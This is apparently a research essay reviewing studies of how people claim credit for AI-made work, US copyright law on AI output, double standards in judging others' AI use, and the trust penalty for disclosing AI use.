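When users approve the result, they also decide to accept all those choices, including ones they may not have noticed. Kim and colleagues showed ten frequent AI users an analysis of their own travel-planning chats. The users then rated their share of the execution 1.8 points lower on a five-point scale. One agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The group was small, and the scores on the screen may have influenced their ratings. Still, if users often overestimate their part, some of the 69% in Use.AI's survey probably claimed more than they had contributed.

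### How people divide the credit

In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (2025), He, Houde and Weisz asked 155 employees of their own company, IBM, to imagine writing a document at work with a partner. The partner was an AI system for half of the employees and a colleague for the other half. The employees divided the authorship on a scale from −3, where they were the sole author, to 3, where the partner was, with 0 meaning equal authorship.

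| What the partner did | Average score, AI partner | Average score, human partner |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Added new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Wrote about half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Turned the person's notes into a coherent text | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Wrote most of the text | 0.59 | 1.19 |
| Wrote the full text on request | 2.05 | 2.70 |

Participants gave the AI less credit than a colleague for the same contribution in every row, although the differences for new ideas and for turning notes into text could be due to chance. This is better evidence than the postcards that people are more willing to claim an AI's work as their own than another person's. Some participants explained their answers by saying that AI is a tool, or that a human has to start the work and take responsibility for publishing it.

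The last row is hard to reconcile with Use.AI's 69%. A score of about 2 means that the AI is the primary author and the person who asked for the text belongs in the acknowledgements. Since no score can be higher than 3, an average of 2.05 means that at most 32% of participants gave themselves an equal or larger share of the authorship (0.95 ÷ 3). The questions differed, because He and colleagues asked about authorship and their scenario didn't mention approval. One participant would have given AI no more than half the authorship if a human directed and reviewed the work, but primary authorship if nobody reviewed it. Nearly a third of their sample developed, designed or studied generative AI for a living. Even so, the gap between 32% and 69% is large, and some people who say that AI-made work belongs to them would probably hesitate to call themselves its main author.

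People who use AI lose some credit simply because they had help. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) cites research by Formosa and colleagues in which people gave a creator less credit as outside help increased, and the drop didn't depend entirely on whether the helper was a human or an AI.

### Revising the draft

Revision can add facts, remove mistakes or change the argument, so it seems a stronger basis for claiming the work than approval does. But Use.AI's respondents accepted revision as a basis only slightly more often. In the postcard experiment, people who could change up to 30 words, a fair part of a postcard, felt more in control of the text than those who had to accept it unchanged, but they didn't feel measurably more ownership. A larger study might have found a small effect.

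People also revise AI drafts to very different degrees, so "I revised it" could mean a few edits or many. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) reports that researchers made fewer edits to AI-generated abstracts when they didn't know where the text came from, while those with PhD-level experience edited AI abstracts heavily.

People's sense of ownership may depend as much on what they change as on how much they change. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) cites research showing that academic writers care most about owning the ideas and content of a piece, whereas creative writers care more about its form and language. A biologist who supplied the findings might feel that a paper was hers even if a chatbot chose most of the words, while a poet who supplied only the subject probably wouldn't feel that way about a poem.

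### Answering for accuracy

In Use.AI's survey, 71% of respondents said that taking responsibility for accuracy was enough to claim authorship. Taking responsibility tells readers whom to complain to, but it adds nothing to the text unless the person also checks it. A newspaper editor is responsible for hundreds of articles a week but is the author of hardly any of them.

Journals such as *Nature* refuse to list AI systems as authors because authors must be accountable for their work, and a language model can't be held to account. It doesn't follow that the user is the author. Some philosophers cited in *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) describe AI output as "authorless works".

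The same paper discusses an argument by Porsdam Mann and colleagues that credit and blame are asymmetric. A manager who sends out a chatbot's report with a wrong sales figure deserves blame because she could have checked it, but she doesn't deserve much praise for the prose if the report is elegantly written. On this view, the 71% are wrong to think that accepting the risk of blame earns them the credit.

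*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that a complete record of who did what wouldn't settle such disputes, because responsibility also depends on the rules of the workplace or profession. Kim and colleagues asked two graduate students to act as teaching assistants and review a student's chatbot logs, along with an analysis of what the AI had contributed, and the two still disagreed. One gave the student's assignment 0, and the other left its original score of 100 unchanged.

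Medical journals require all of Use.AI's grounds together. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires an author to contribute significantly to the conception of the work or the analysis of its data, to draft the work or revise it critically, to approve the final version, and to take responsibility for it. A person who did all this with an AI draft would have a good claim to be its author, but Use.AI's respondents accepted much less.

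### What copyright law protects

American copyright law gives less weight to instructions than Use.AI's respondents do. The U.S. Copyright Office concluded that AI output qualifies for copyright only where a human "has determined sufficient expressive elements" (*Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*, 2025). Creative changes to the output can qualify, and so can human work that remains perceptible in it. The Office's report says prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to qualify, "given current generally available technology" (quoted in IPWatchdog's *Part Two*, 2025).

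The Office illustrated this with an AI-generated picture of a cat in a robe. The picture included what the prompt specified, but the system determined the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, and added an incongruous human hand, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*. A prompt for a two-page sales report leaves even more to the chatbot, which writes nearly every sentence. The Office also rejected the argument that repeated prompting changes this.

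In the best-known American case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that a work must "be authored in the first instance by a human being". It reasoned that the Copyright Act makes little sense if machines can be authors because, for example, the Act ties the length of protection to the author's lifetime and lets the author's heirs inherit rights. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The appeals court didn't decide whether Thaler himself could be the author, because he had raised that argument too late, so the ruling has little bearing on people who prompt a chatbot and claim the result for themselves.

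Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make a picture with the image generator Midjourney, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*. He then altered it in Photoshop and enlarged it. The finished picture, *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, won first place at the 2022 Colorado State Fair, and Allen applied to register copyright in the whole image. The Copyright Office was willing to register his own changes if he disclaimed the part Midjourney had made, but he refused and sued in *Allen v. Perlmutter*.

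Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that Allen compares AI to a camera. The comparison is partly fair, since a photographer doesn't choose every leaf on a tree either. In January 2026, the government replied in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* that Allen supplied ideas and picked his favourite result, but Midjourney determined what the picture looked like. In its view, the effort he put into the prompts makes no difference. Copyright and psychology differ most clearly on effort, because people in Joshi and Vogel's experiments felt more ownership when prompting took more effort.

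The law firm McBrayer expected a decision in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending in late May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and the Artificial Inventor Project's timeline of the case showed no ruling at the end of August.

Some other countries are more generous to AI users. He and colleagues note two Chinese court decisions that allowed copyright in AI-generated material. In one, *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court accepted a user as the author of a picture made with the image generator Stable Diffusion, because the user's choice of prompts and settings reflected their own judgement. British law, as He and colleagues described it in 2025, gives the copyright in a computer-generated work to whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for its creation. A person who prompts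 a chatbot and approves the result could plausibly qualify under that rule, so the 69% might be legally right in Britain but not in the United States.

### One article in three versions

Suppose a physiotherapist in the United States wants an article about back pain for her clinic's website. She could type a one-line prompt, read the chatbot's article and post it unchanged. She could correct its advice, add two cases from her practice and reorder the sections. Or she could treat the draft as notes and rewrite it in her own words.

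| | Prompted | Revised | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling that it is hers | Probably weak | Depends on what she changed | Probably strong |
| Share of the credit others would give her | Small | Larger, especially for the cases | Most of it, unless the ideas are the chatbot's |
| US copyright | None in the chatbot's text | In her additions and creative changes | In her own wording |
| Answerable for errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |

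The first two rows are estimates based on the experiments, and the third follows the Copyright Office's position, which the courts may reject. A rival clinic could copy the prompted article word for word. It could also copy the chatbot's sentences from the revised version, but not her account of the two cases. If she registered that version, she would have to disclaim the chatbot's part unless it was trivial.

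Copyright covers wording, not ideas, so the rewritten article could legally be hers even if the chatbot had thought of its whole argument. Participants in the study by He and colleagues would probably still want the chatbot credited, because on average they gave secondary authorship to an AI that contributed new ideas.

The last row doesn't change. If an exercise in the article injures a patient, it hardly matters to him whether she wrote the instructions or only approved them.

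### Whether directing is authorship

People routinely call a film the director's, even if the director didn't write the script, act or operate the camera. People also publish ghostwritten memoirs under their own names, and few readers feel cheated when they learn that a politician had help. If directing and approving are enough in those cases, it seems arbitrary to refuse the same credit to someone who directs a machine, which has no career or feelings to harm. *What Makes Creation Human?* adds that when AI can easily produce endless options, a person's main contribution may be evaluating, selecting, rejecting and combining them.

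Mike Taylor, who heads technology consulting at the media company Every, runs a test himself and dictates what he did and what happened. An AI then writes most of the text, which he reads and revises. This cuts a day's writing to two hours. He says he would never ask an AI to write up a test he hadn't performed. His readers want to know what happened in the test, and only he can tell them. He can reasonably call such an article largely his own, even though it is AI-made in the sense used here.

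The comparison with film directors supports a narrower claim, though. A director can ask for another take and say exactly what should change, while someone who types one line and accepts the first result has made almost none of the choices. Films also credit the people who did the rest of the work, and nobody takes "directed by" to mean that the director also wrote the music. The equivalent for a chatbot user would be a byline that mentions the chatbot.

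Ghostwriting is closer to undisclosed AI use, but people accept it mainly where they expect it. A student who buys an essay is also using a ghostwriter, and her teacher would call it cheating even if she had given detailed instructions and approved every page, because the mark is supposed to measure her ability to write the essay. TechRadar concludes that anyone who prompts and revises is an editor rather than the author, which fits the student's case better than Taylor's.

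The main objection to treating direction as authorship is that audiences infer skill and effort from a name. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two very short stories, which was labelled as human-written, labelled as AI-written, or given no author. The labels affected how much effort readers thought had gone into the story, and readers who inferred more effort enjoyed it more. Yet the labels had no reliable effect on average enjoyment or creativity ratings. In short fiction by strangers, then, a wrong conclusion about effort may do readers little harm.

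Undisclosed AI use can harm readers more when they use the work to judge the person. An employer reading a writing sample wants to know how well the applicant writes without being told what to fix, and a friend receiving a condolence letter may care more about the time it took than about the wording. The sender may sincerely believe the text is hers because she asked for it and approved it, but the reader will still have learned something false about her.

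## Why people may judge others' AI use more strictly than their own

Someone who sincerely considers a report written by a chatbot to be her own work may still object when a colleague sends her a chatbot-written report. Use.AI did not publish how many respondents wanted disclosure only from other people, so the best evidence comes from experiments.

### Measuring a double standard

Researchers can ask the same people whether they themselves should disclose AI's part in a report and whether a colleague should. This shows directly how many people apply different rules to themselves and to others. But anyone who sees the two questions together can guess what the researchers are comparing, and may give matching answers to look fair.

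The alternative is to randomly assign people to judge either themselves or someone else, with the question otherwise worded identically. Participants then can't adjust one answer to fit the other, and a difference too large for chance must come from the change of person. Because each participant judges only one case, this design can't show which individuals have a double standard, but it does set a minimum for how many do. If 70% say a colleague should disclose and 50% say they should do so themselves, at least 20% of people would be stricter with the colleague. The share could be as high as 50% if another 30% would be stricter with themselves.

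### Judging the use of AI

Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *People have different expectations for their own versus others' use*, tried both designs. In August 2021 they showed 477 British adults examples of AI tools that altered a person's writing, voice or video image. Each participant rated both open and secret use of every tool on a five-point scale. Secret use scored 2.72 for acceptability, and open use scored 3.41.

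A year later the researchers randomly assigned 765 Americans to judge either their own use or other people's, and either open or secret use. Open use now scored only about three points higher than secret use on a scale from 0 to 100, a difference that could be due to chance. The country and the scale had also changed, but people probably care more about secrecy when they see both open and secret use in a questionnaire.

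The Americans rated the acceptability of their own AI use at 52.9 and other people's at 57.6, so on average they were slightly stricter with themselves. According to the paper's text, this difference was statistically significant, but according to a figure caption, the ratings did not differ. The result was similar for open and secret use. The study therefore provides no evidence that people condemn others' secret AI use more than their own, although it could have missed a difference of a few points.

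The large gap was in expected use. Participants rated the likelihood of using such tools at 40 for themselves and 71 for others. Both groups were representative samples, so if the ratings reflect real use, people were underestimating their own use or overestimating everyone else's. Participants also found AI use more acceptable in others than in themselves, so they do not seem to hold others to a stricter rule, although PsyPost's *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* suggests otherwise.

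*Acceptability lies in the eye of the beholder* (Celiktutan, Klesse and Tuk, 2024) reports nine studies with 4,498 participants on using ChatGPT for tasks such as job applications and student assignments. Half of the participants made something with ChatGPT or imagined doing so, and the other half thought about someone else making the same thing. Participants credited themselves with about 54% of the output but gave another person only about 38%, according to Rotterdam School of Management (2024), where the three researchers worked.

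Participants thought that they used ChatGPT mainly for inspiration and that others used it to outsource the work. They also found their own use more acceptable than others' use, by 12.6% for a cover letter, according to *It's ok if I use AI, but not if you do* in the newsletter Science Says. No other team seems to have repeated this acceptability comparison in 2025 or 2026.

The two teams asked about very different tools. Purcell and colleagues collected their data before ChatGPT's release, and two of their three examples altered a person's voice or video image. Their American participants rated their familiarity with such tools at only 27 out of 100. People may be strict with themselves about an unfamiliar tool that alters their face on video, and more relaxed about a chatbot that has just helped them with a cover letter. The ChatGPT studies are the closer match for Use.AI's survey.

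### Judging disclosure

Someone can accept a colleague's use of AI and still want to know about it. Fang, Wen and Lee tested views on disclosure itself in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026). In August 2025, 727 American adults each read one scenario that randomly cast them as the writer or the reader of a text, such as a cover letter, a history article or a travel blog. They then answered yes or no when asked if it was necessary to disclose the use of AI.

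The scenarios stated that no rule explicitly prohibited AI. They also described whether the writer could have managed without it, how much effort she had made, whether she had steered it towards a plan or let it lead, and how much of its text she had kept. Readers and writers received matching descriptions.

Writers had 79.7% lower odds than readers of calling disclosure necessary, where odds are the number of people who say yes divided by the number who say no. For example, if 70% of readers considered disclosure necessary, 32% of writers with similar attitudes would.

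Even that applies only to the scenarios in which the writer let the AI lead. The gap almost disappeared when she steered the AI. The table gives both results and an average over all the scenarios, calculated from the published model by assuming that each description appeared equally often.

| Scenario | Writers' odds of calling disclosure necessary, compared with readers' | Share of writers, if 70% of readers said yes |
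|---|---|---|
| The AI led | 80% lower | 32% |
| The writer steered the AI | 5% lower | 69% |
| Average over all scenarios | About 52% lower | 53% |

The gap closed mainly because readers became less strict. Their odds of calling disclosure necessary were 71% lower when the writer had steered the AI. Fang and colleagues report that steering raised those odds among writers, but a rough calculation from their standard errors suggests that this increase could be due to chance. Who was in charge seems to matter to readers, but it may not matter to writers.

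Other results are less clear. People considered disclosure more necessary when the writer had kept much of the AI's text, but her effort made no measurable difference. They also reportedly wanted disclosure more when she couldn't have managed without AI. That finding is uncertain because the paper's appendix appears to swap the labels for "could have managed without AI" and "couldn't have". If the researchers also swapped them in the analysis, the finding would be reversed.

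People judge others' AI use much more strictly than their own in the scenarios where the AI led, which AI-made work usually resembles. Part of this gap may come from people's roles, since disclosure gives a reader information but puts a writer's reputation at risk. Asking a third group to judge a stranger's text that they had no reason to read would show whether people favour themselves or just the side they are on.

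Use.AI's totals show no gap between how strictly people judge others' AI use and their own, unless one is hidden in the undecided answers. The totals look more like the result for writers who steered the AI, and respondents may have pictured themselves doing that.

### What could cause the difference

Four explanations seem plausible, and each implies a different way of closing the gap.

| Explanation | What should close the gap |
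|---|---|
| People know their own effort but have to guess other people's | Telling them exactly what the other person did |
| People picture different kinds of work | Describing the same piece of work to everyone |
| People make excuses for themselves | Taking away the excuse, or the chance to think of one |
| People want a rule for everyone but won't disclose alone | Assuring them that others will disclose too |

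A manager who spends an hour correcting a chatbot's report remembers that hour, but she sees only the finished version of a colleague's report and may assume he pasted in the chatbot's text. The results of Celiktutan and colleagues fit this explanation well, because their participants disagreed about how people used ChatGPT as well as whether the use was acceptable.

Lack of information about others may explain only part of the difference. Participants were randomly assigned to judge either themselves or someone else, so the two groups should have used ChatGPT in much the same way. Yet the average estimate was 54% for people's own contribution and 38% for someone else's, so people probably overestimate their own contribution, underestimate other people's, or both. Tuk, one of the researchers, thinks they overestimate their own.

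*AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) cites an account by Skulmowski in which AI makes a task feel easier, so people overrate their own ability and then forget what the AI contributed. This could lead them to judge others' AI use more strictly than their own. A manager who forgets in this way would need a record of her own AI use as much as a record of her colleague's.

Respondents could also judge others more strictly without making any error if they picture different kinds of work. A respondent may think of a memo she had a chatbot proofread when asked about her own work, but of a student handing in a chatbot's essay when asked about others. Rai and Holyoak (2011) describe an accusation of hypocrisy as a claim that someone applies different standards to "essentially identical cases", which these two are not. The Next Web reported that Use.AI asked about "equivalent tasks", but respondents could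 still have imagined different amounts of AI help with the same task.

Neither explanation fully accounts for the results of the disclosure experiment. Readers in that experiment knew as much as writers about how the AI had been used, and both groups judged the same kinds of text. If these explanations were enough, the gap between the groups should have disappeared in every scenario, but it remained large when the AI led.

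### Making excuses

For decades, psychologists have studied how people excuse their own behavior, mostly using minor selfish choices. *In a Very Different Voice* (Batson and colleagues, 1997) describes experiments in which participants divided an attractive task and a dull task between themselves and another person. In the first study, 16 of 20 took the attractive task, but only one of the 20 said afterwards that this was moral.

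The researchers then suggested to another 20 participants that they toss a coin. Ten did, and nine of those ten still ended up with the better task. A fair coin would favour at least nine of ten people only about 1% of the time. Batson and colleagues concluded that people wanted to appear moral and still benefit.

Valdesolo and DeSteno used a similar choice to compare how people judge themselves and others. Live Science's *Why We're All Moral Hypocrites* reports that 85% of 42 participants gave themselves the short, easy task and considered this fair. People who watched someone else do the same thought it less fair. But when participants had to memorise a string of digits while judging, they judged their own choice to be as unfair as another person's, according to Northeastern University. This suggests that people notice their own unfairness at first and need spare attention to justify it.

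A larger replication of related work gives reason for caution. In 2007, Valdesolo and DeSteno found, with 76 participants, that people also excused members of their own group. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"*, by Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel, repeated that experiment online with 610 people. After leaving out those who had taken the harder task, the researchers found that participants generally judged members of the other group to be as fair as themselves. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Sense of Moral Hypocrisy*, only people who identified strongly with their arbitrary group favoured it. The bias did appear in a second experiment, with 606 Democrats and Republicans.

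People may be lenient with themselves mainly when they have an excuse. Dong and Bocian (2023) tested this with an AI adviser in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*. About half of their 587 American participants imagined that either they or someone called Riley had split $10 with a stranger and kept $8. An AI system called Delphi had given its opinion beforehand on whether the split was ethical. Participants then rated the person's conduct from −50 to 50.

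| Delphi's opinion of keeping $8 | Rating of oneself | Rating of Riley |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

Participants judged themselves more leniently than Riley with the AI's approval, but more strictly without it. The researchers suggest that timing could also matter, because people may set themselves high standards before they act and relax them afterwards. That could help reconcile Purcell and colleagues' results with those of Celiktutan and colleagues. But it also makes the explanation hard to test, because leniency and strictness can both support it unless researchers specify in advance which excuses should work.

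Self-excusing fits the disclosure experiment fairly well. The gap between writers and readers was widest when the AI had led, which is when a writer has most to excuse. The lack of clear rules on disclosure may make it easier for writers to excuse themselves. One of Fang and colleagues' participants wrote, "There is no specific rule requiring disclosure." Others pointed out that using AI was common practice, although a reader could say the same. Nobody seems to have tried the digit-memorising test on AI disclosure. If self-excusing is the cause, writers who are memorising digits should judge disclosure to be about as necessary as readers do.

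### Disclosing alone

Some people who stay silent about their AI use may be acting consistently. Suppose Ana and Ben write reports for the same manager, and both use a chatbot. Each must decide whether to tell her. The invented numbers in the table below show how good each outcome is for Ana (first) and Ben (second).

| | Ben discloses | Ben stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Ana discloses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
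| Ana stays silent | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both disclose, the manager compares them on equal terms and neither has to worry about being found out. If both stay silent, they are still on equal terms, but either could be found out. If only Ana discloses, her report looks like it took less work than Ben's, and he benefits from the comparison.

Ana does better by staying silent whether Ben discloses (4 rather than 3) or stays silent (2 rather than 0). The same is true for Ben, so both stay silent and get 2, although each would get 3 if both disclosed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Ana has good reason to support a rule that makes both of them disclose, and to keep her own AI use to herself until one exists.

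Ana's position is consistent because the rule she wants would bind her too. A person can likewise vote for higher taxes without voluntarily paying extra in the meantime. But if Use.AI had asked Ana its two questions, she could have said that she wouldn't disclose and that others should, and the press would have counted her as a hypocrite. To distinguish her position from hypocrisy, a pollster would have to ask whether she would obey a rule that applied to everyone, and whether she blames Ben for not disclosing now. If she does blame him, she has a double standard. Even if she doesn't, her manager still gets a false impression of who wrote the report.

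Some people would dislike being the only one with something to hide. If Ana felt this way, staying silent while Ben discloses might be worth 2.5 to her instead of 4. Disclosing would then be worth 3p and silence 2.5p + 2(1 − p), where p is the chance that Ben discloses, so she would disclose if she thought p was above 80%. Seeing colleagues disclose might be enough to persuade people like this to do the same. With the original numbers, Ana would still need an enforced rule to make her disclose.

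The advantage of silence in these tables is realistic. Experiments have measured a penalty for disclosing AI use, and readers who are told nothing may not suspect it. PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* describes two experiments from *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) in which people judged the sender of a message. Participants who knew nothing about its source assumed as much mental effort as participants who knew a human had written it did. Those who often sent AI-written messages themselves were no more suspicious.

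This seems to conflict with the finding that people expect others to use AI a lot. People probably expect it when a researcher raises the subject, but don't think about AI when they read an ordinary message. If so, a writer who doesn't mention using AI usually gets full credit for the work.

There is less evidence that people would disclose if others did. In interviews for *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), 8 of 19 computing students said they were comfortable sharing their AI use only in certain settings, such as with close friends or where others were already using AI openly. Many hid it from classmates and teachers by closing tabs or dimming their screens, and they didn't disclose it even when they felt guilty about hiding it. One of Fang and colleagues' participants wanted to disclose but feared driving away readers critical of AI. These people could be waiting for others to disclose first,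 but the students may also trust their friends more.

### Which explanation fits best

For judgements of AI use, the evidence favours the first explanation, that people think they know how much they contributed and assume others contributed less. But the nine studies supporting it all come from one team, and the one comparable experiment on acceptability found a small difference in the opposite direction.

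For disclosure, people's own interests probably matter more, at least when the AI did most of the work, since the gap persisted in that case even though both sides had the same facts. Reluctance to disclose explains this result less well on its own, because participants were judging whether disclosure was necessary, not whether they would disclose. Someone in Ana's position could consider disclosure necessary and still not do it. But she might also take "necessary" to mean that a rule requires it, and then answer no.

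Reluctance to be the only one disclosing could still explain much of the silence in Use.AI's survey, which asked people what they would do. An experiment could test this by telling some office workers that 20% of their colleagues disclose AI use and others that 80% do, then asking both groups whether they would disclose it in their own next report. If more of the second group said yes, some of the people now staying silent would disclose once they believed enough of their colleagues did too.

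## What a person risks by disclosing and by hiding

How many colleagues would have to disclose first depends partly on what a person loses by disclosing, and partly on what they would lose if they stayed silent and someone found out. Researchers have measured the first loss many times but the second only rarely, and the chance of being found out is still mostly guesswork.

### Losing trust

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. In every experiment, trust fell when somebody disclosed using AI. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. The two researchers write in EGADE's *I Use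 AI at Work* that legal analysts and hiring managers also reacted badly.

These percentages are changes in average ratings, so they don't mean that 16% of the students stopped trusting the professor. They also depend on where the rating scale starts. In a later experiment, reported in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. One group learned that the director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT. The other saw a spinning "loading" symbol and no mention of AI. Average trust in the director was 2.38 in the first group and 2.81 in the second, a difference of 15%. If the scale started at 1, though, trust fell from 1.81 points above the minimum to 1.38, a drop of 24%.

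Dividing the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary, avoids this problem. The result is 0.46, a little below what psychologists usually call a medium effect. If the answers followed a bell curve, a random person from the group that heard nothing about AI would trust the director more than a random person from the other group about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if disclosure made no difference. With only 94 participants, the true fall in trust could be anywhere from about 2% to 29%. A dismissal letter is also an unflattering use of AI, although a second experiment with the same design gave similar results.

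Schilke and Reimann think people first notice that using AI isn't normal, then doubt the user's commitment and sincerity. Participants' ratings fit this sequence, but the researchers only measured these impressions and did not vary them one at a time, so they can't be sure that one leads to the next.

In most such experiments, people in the comparison group had no particular reason to think of AI, so the penalty mostly comes from learning that someone used it. Schilke told Ober that being candid can win back some trust, but that the penalty may outweigh this benefit. According to EGADE, trust fell even when people already knew about the AI, and it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory.

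### Looking lazy or less able

Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, studied how people judge a person's effort and ability. Their four experiments had more than 4,400 participants, according to Dolan (2025) in *People who use AI may pay a social price*.

In the first study, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to think them lazier, more replaceable, less competent and less diligent. They were also less willing to tell anyone they had used the tool.

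The second experiment suggested that they were right to worry. The researchers gave 1,215 people short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, from a coworker or from no one. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent, less diligent and less independent than either of the other groups. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) explain in an earlier poster, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work*, that AI reduces the effort and ability a person needs to get a result, so observers can't tell how much of either the person has.

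The researchers told participants which of the people described had used AI, so none of those people disclosed it themselves. The low ratings therefore result from other people knowing about the AI use, however they learn of it. Someone who hides her AI use would presumably get the same low ratings if she were found out, plus any penalty for hiding it.

The penalty can also affect decisions with money at stake. In the third experiment, 1,718 people played hiring managers, knowing that their pay would depend on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while managers who frequently used it were more likely to prefer candidates who used it daily.

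In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate the same piece of Python code. Engineers who believed that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. Reif and her colleagues varied age, gender and occupation across 384 descriptions and found no such pattern. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics* tested advertisements for invented family doctors on 1,030 people. Doctors who said they used AI seemed less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, largely regardless of the doctor's demographics. Women and older people may face a larger penalty in engineering, but the evidence doesn't show that they do everywhere.

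A strong reputation doesn't seem to protect people from the penalty. Carnevale (2026), in *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they’ve collaborated with AI*, describes an experiment with Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent in which all participants heard the same short piece of video game music. Some believed the film composer Hans Zimmer had written it, and others believed a first-year music student had. Learning that the composer had collaborated with AI damaged both composers' reputations. Participants did assume that Zimmer had relied on AI less than the student had, so fame affected how they divided the credit. Carnevale gives no figures, so the damage can't be compared with the losses in other studies.

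People may also think less of the work itself. In *Me vs. the machine?*, participants read advice that ChatGPT had written. Those who knew this rated the advice less effective, lower in quality and less authentic than did those who believed another online worker had written it.

### "Ten times lazier"

The Next Web's article on the Use.AI survey cites a finding that colleagues judge workers who disclose AI use to be ten times lazier. The finding comes from a study of American knowledge workers by Atlassian, which sells workplace software, including AI tools. Allwork.Space's *Most Workers Use AI* (2026) reported the study in June.

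According to Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, colleagues evaluating identical work rated AI users as "10 times lazier" and were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend them for high-visibility projects. The tenfold figure can't be a ratio of average ratings on a 1-to-7 scale, because the highest rating is only seven times the lowest. It more likely compares the shares of colleagues who called the person lazy. If 2% said so about someone who didn't mention AI and 20% about someone who did, the ratio would be ten, but 80% would still not have called the AI user lazy.

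The 24-point gap means that if 60% of colleagues would recommend a worker who didn't mention using AI, about 36% would recommend her after she disclosed it, which is a serious loss if she hopes for promotion.

The Next Web uses the laziness figure to help explain why many people keep quiet about using AI. Yet in the same Atlassian study, nearly 80% of workers said they were entirely open about it with their managers and peers. Some may have exaggerated, but by these figures the penalty isn't stopping most people from disclosing.

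| Study | Who judged | Loss after learning of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Schilke and Reimann, in Ober | Students, investors and clients | 16%, 18% and 20% of trust |
| Schilke and Reimann, warehouse letter | 94 Americans | 15% of trust |
| Acar and colleagues | 1,026 engineers | 9% of rated competence |
| Atlassian | American knowledge workers | 24 points fewer recommendations |

### When the penalty shrinks

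In the last experiment by Reif and her colleagues, 1,006 people evaluated candidates for tasks such as handwriting notes or sending personalised emails. AI users seemed a poor fit for the handwriting, especially to people who didn't use AI themselves. For the emails, AI users seemed slightly better suited than non-users.

How people react to AI use may depend on what they expect the effort to express. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett in which using AI to write code or organise schedules attracted far less criticism than using it for social tasks. Everett explained that people who hand social tasks to AI seem to care less about what those tasks represent. A manager might therefore lose little by saying a chatbot built her spreadsheet, but much more by saying it wrote her speech for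 a colleague's retirement.

Evaluators' own use of AI matters too, though studies disagree on how. Dolan reports that frequent AI users were less likely to think other users were lazy. Schilke and Reimann found that evaluators' frequent use of AI did not reduce the loss of trust, but a positive attitude to technology or a belief that AI is accurate did. The studies measured different opinions, and people who use AI every day because their employer insists on it may not think any better of it.

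Disclosing AI use may be easiest at workplaces that celebrate AI. Atlassian found that the laziness penalty almost disappeared at such companies, and that colleagues rated AI users as more efficient than workers who didn't disclose. But companies that celebrate AI probably attract people who like it, so the celebration may not be the cause. Atlassian also sells AI tools to employers, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

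Choosing gentler words seems to help less. Schilke and Reimann tried saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed it, and trust still fell. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, by Long, Oyewole and colleagues, reports an experiment with health posts on social media in which the label "edited by AI" reduced the posts' credibility at least as much as "generated by AI". Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins also found a penalty for both AI-written and AI-assisted messages in a study of 547 people.

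A fuller explanation might work better than a label. Long and colleagues cite research by Altay and Gilardi in which the penalty disappeared once people read a definition that made clear AI had played only a limited part. But Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports that learning that AI was used affected news readers more than detailed explanations reassured them. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed one, and concluded that some disclosures do not reduce trust. About two-thirds of participants preferred detailed disclosures, and most of those who preferred one line wanted the option to read more.

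The penalty could fade as AI becomes ordinary. If Schilke and Reimann are right that it begins with surprise, people should react less once AI use stops surprising them. *Inspired or entitled?* similarly argues that when nearly everybody uses AI, knowing that a colleague uses it reveals little about her. But the penalty was still present in Atlassian's 2026 study, even though 94% of the workers in it had used AI in the previous month. A new generation may not remove it either, since younger participants in the study of family doctors reacted more strongly than older ones.

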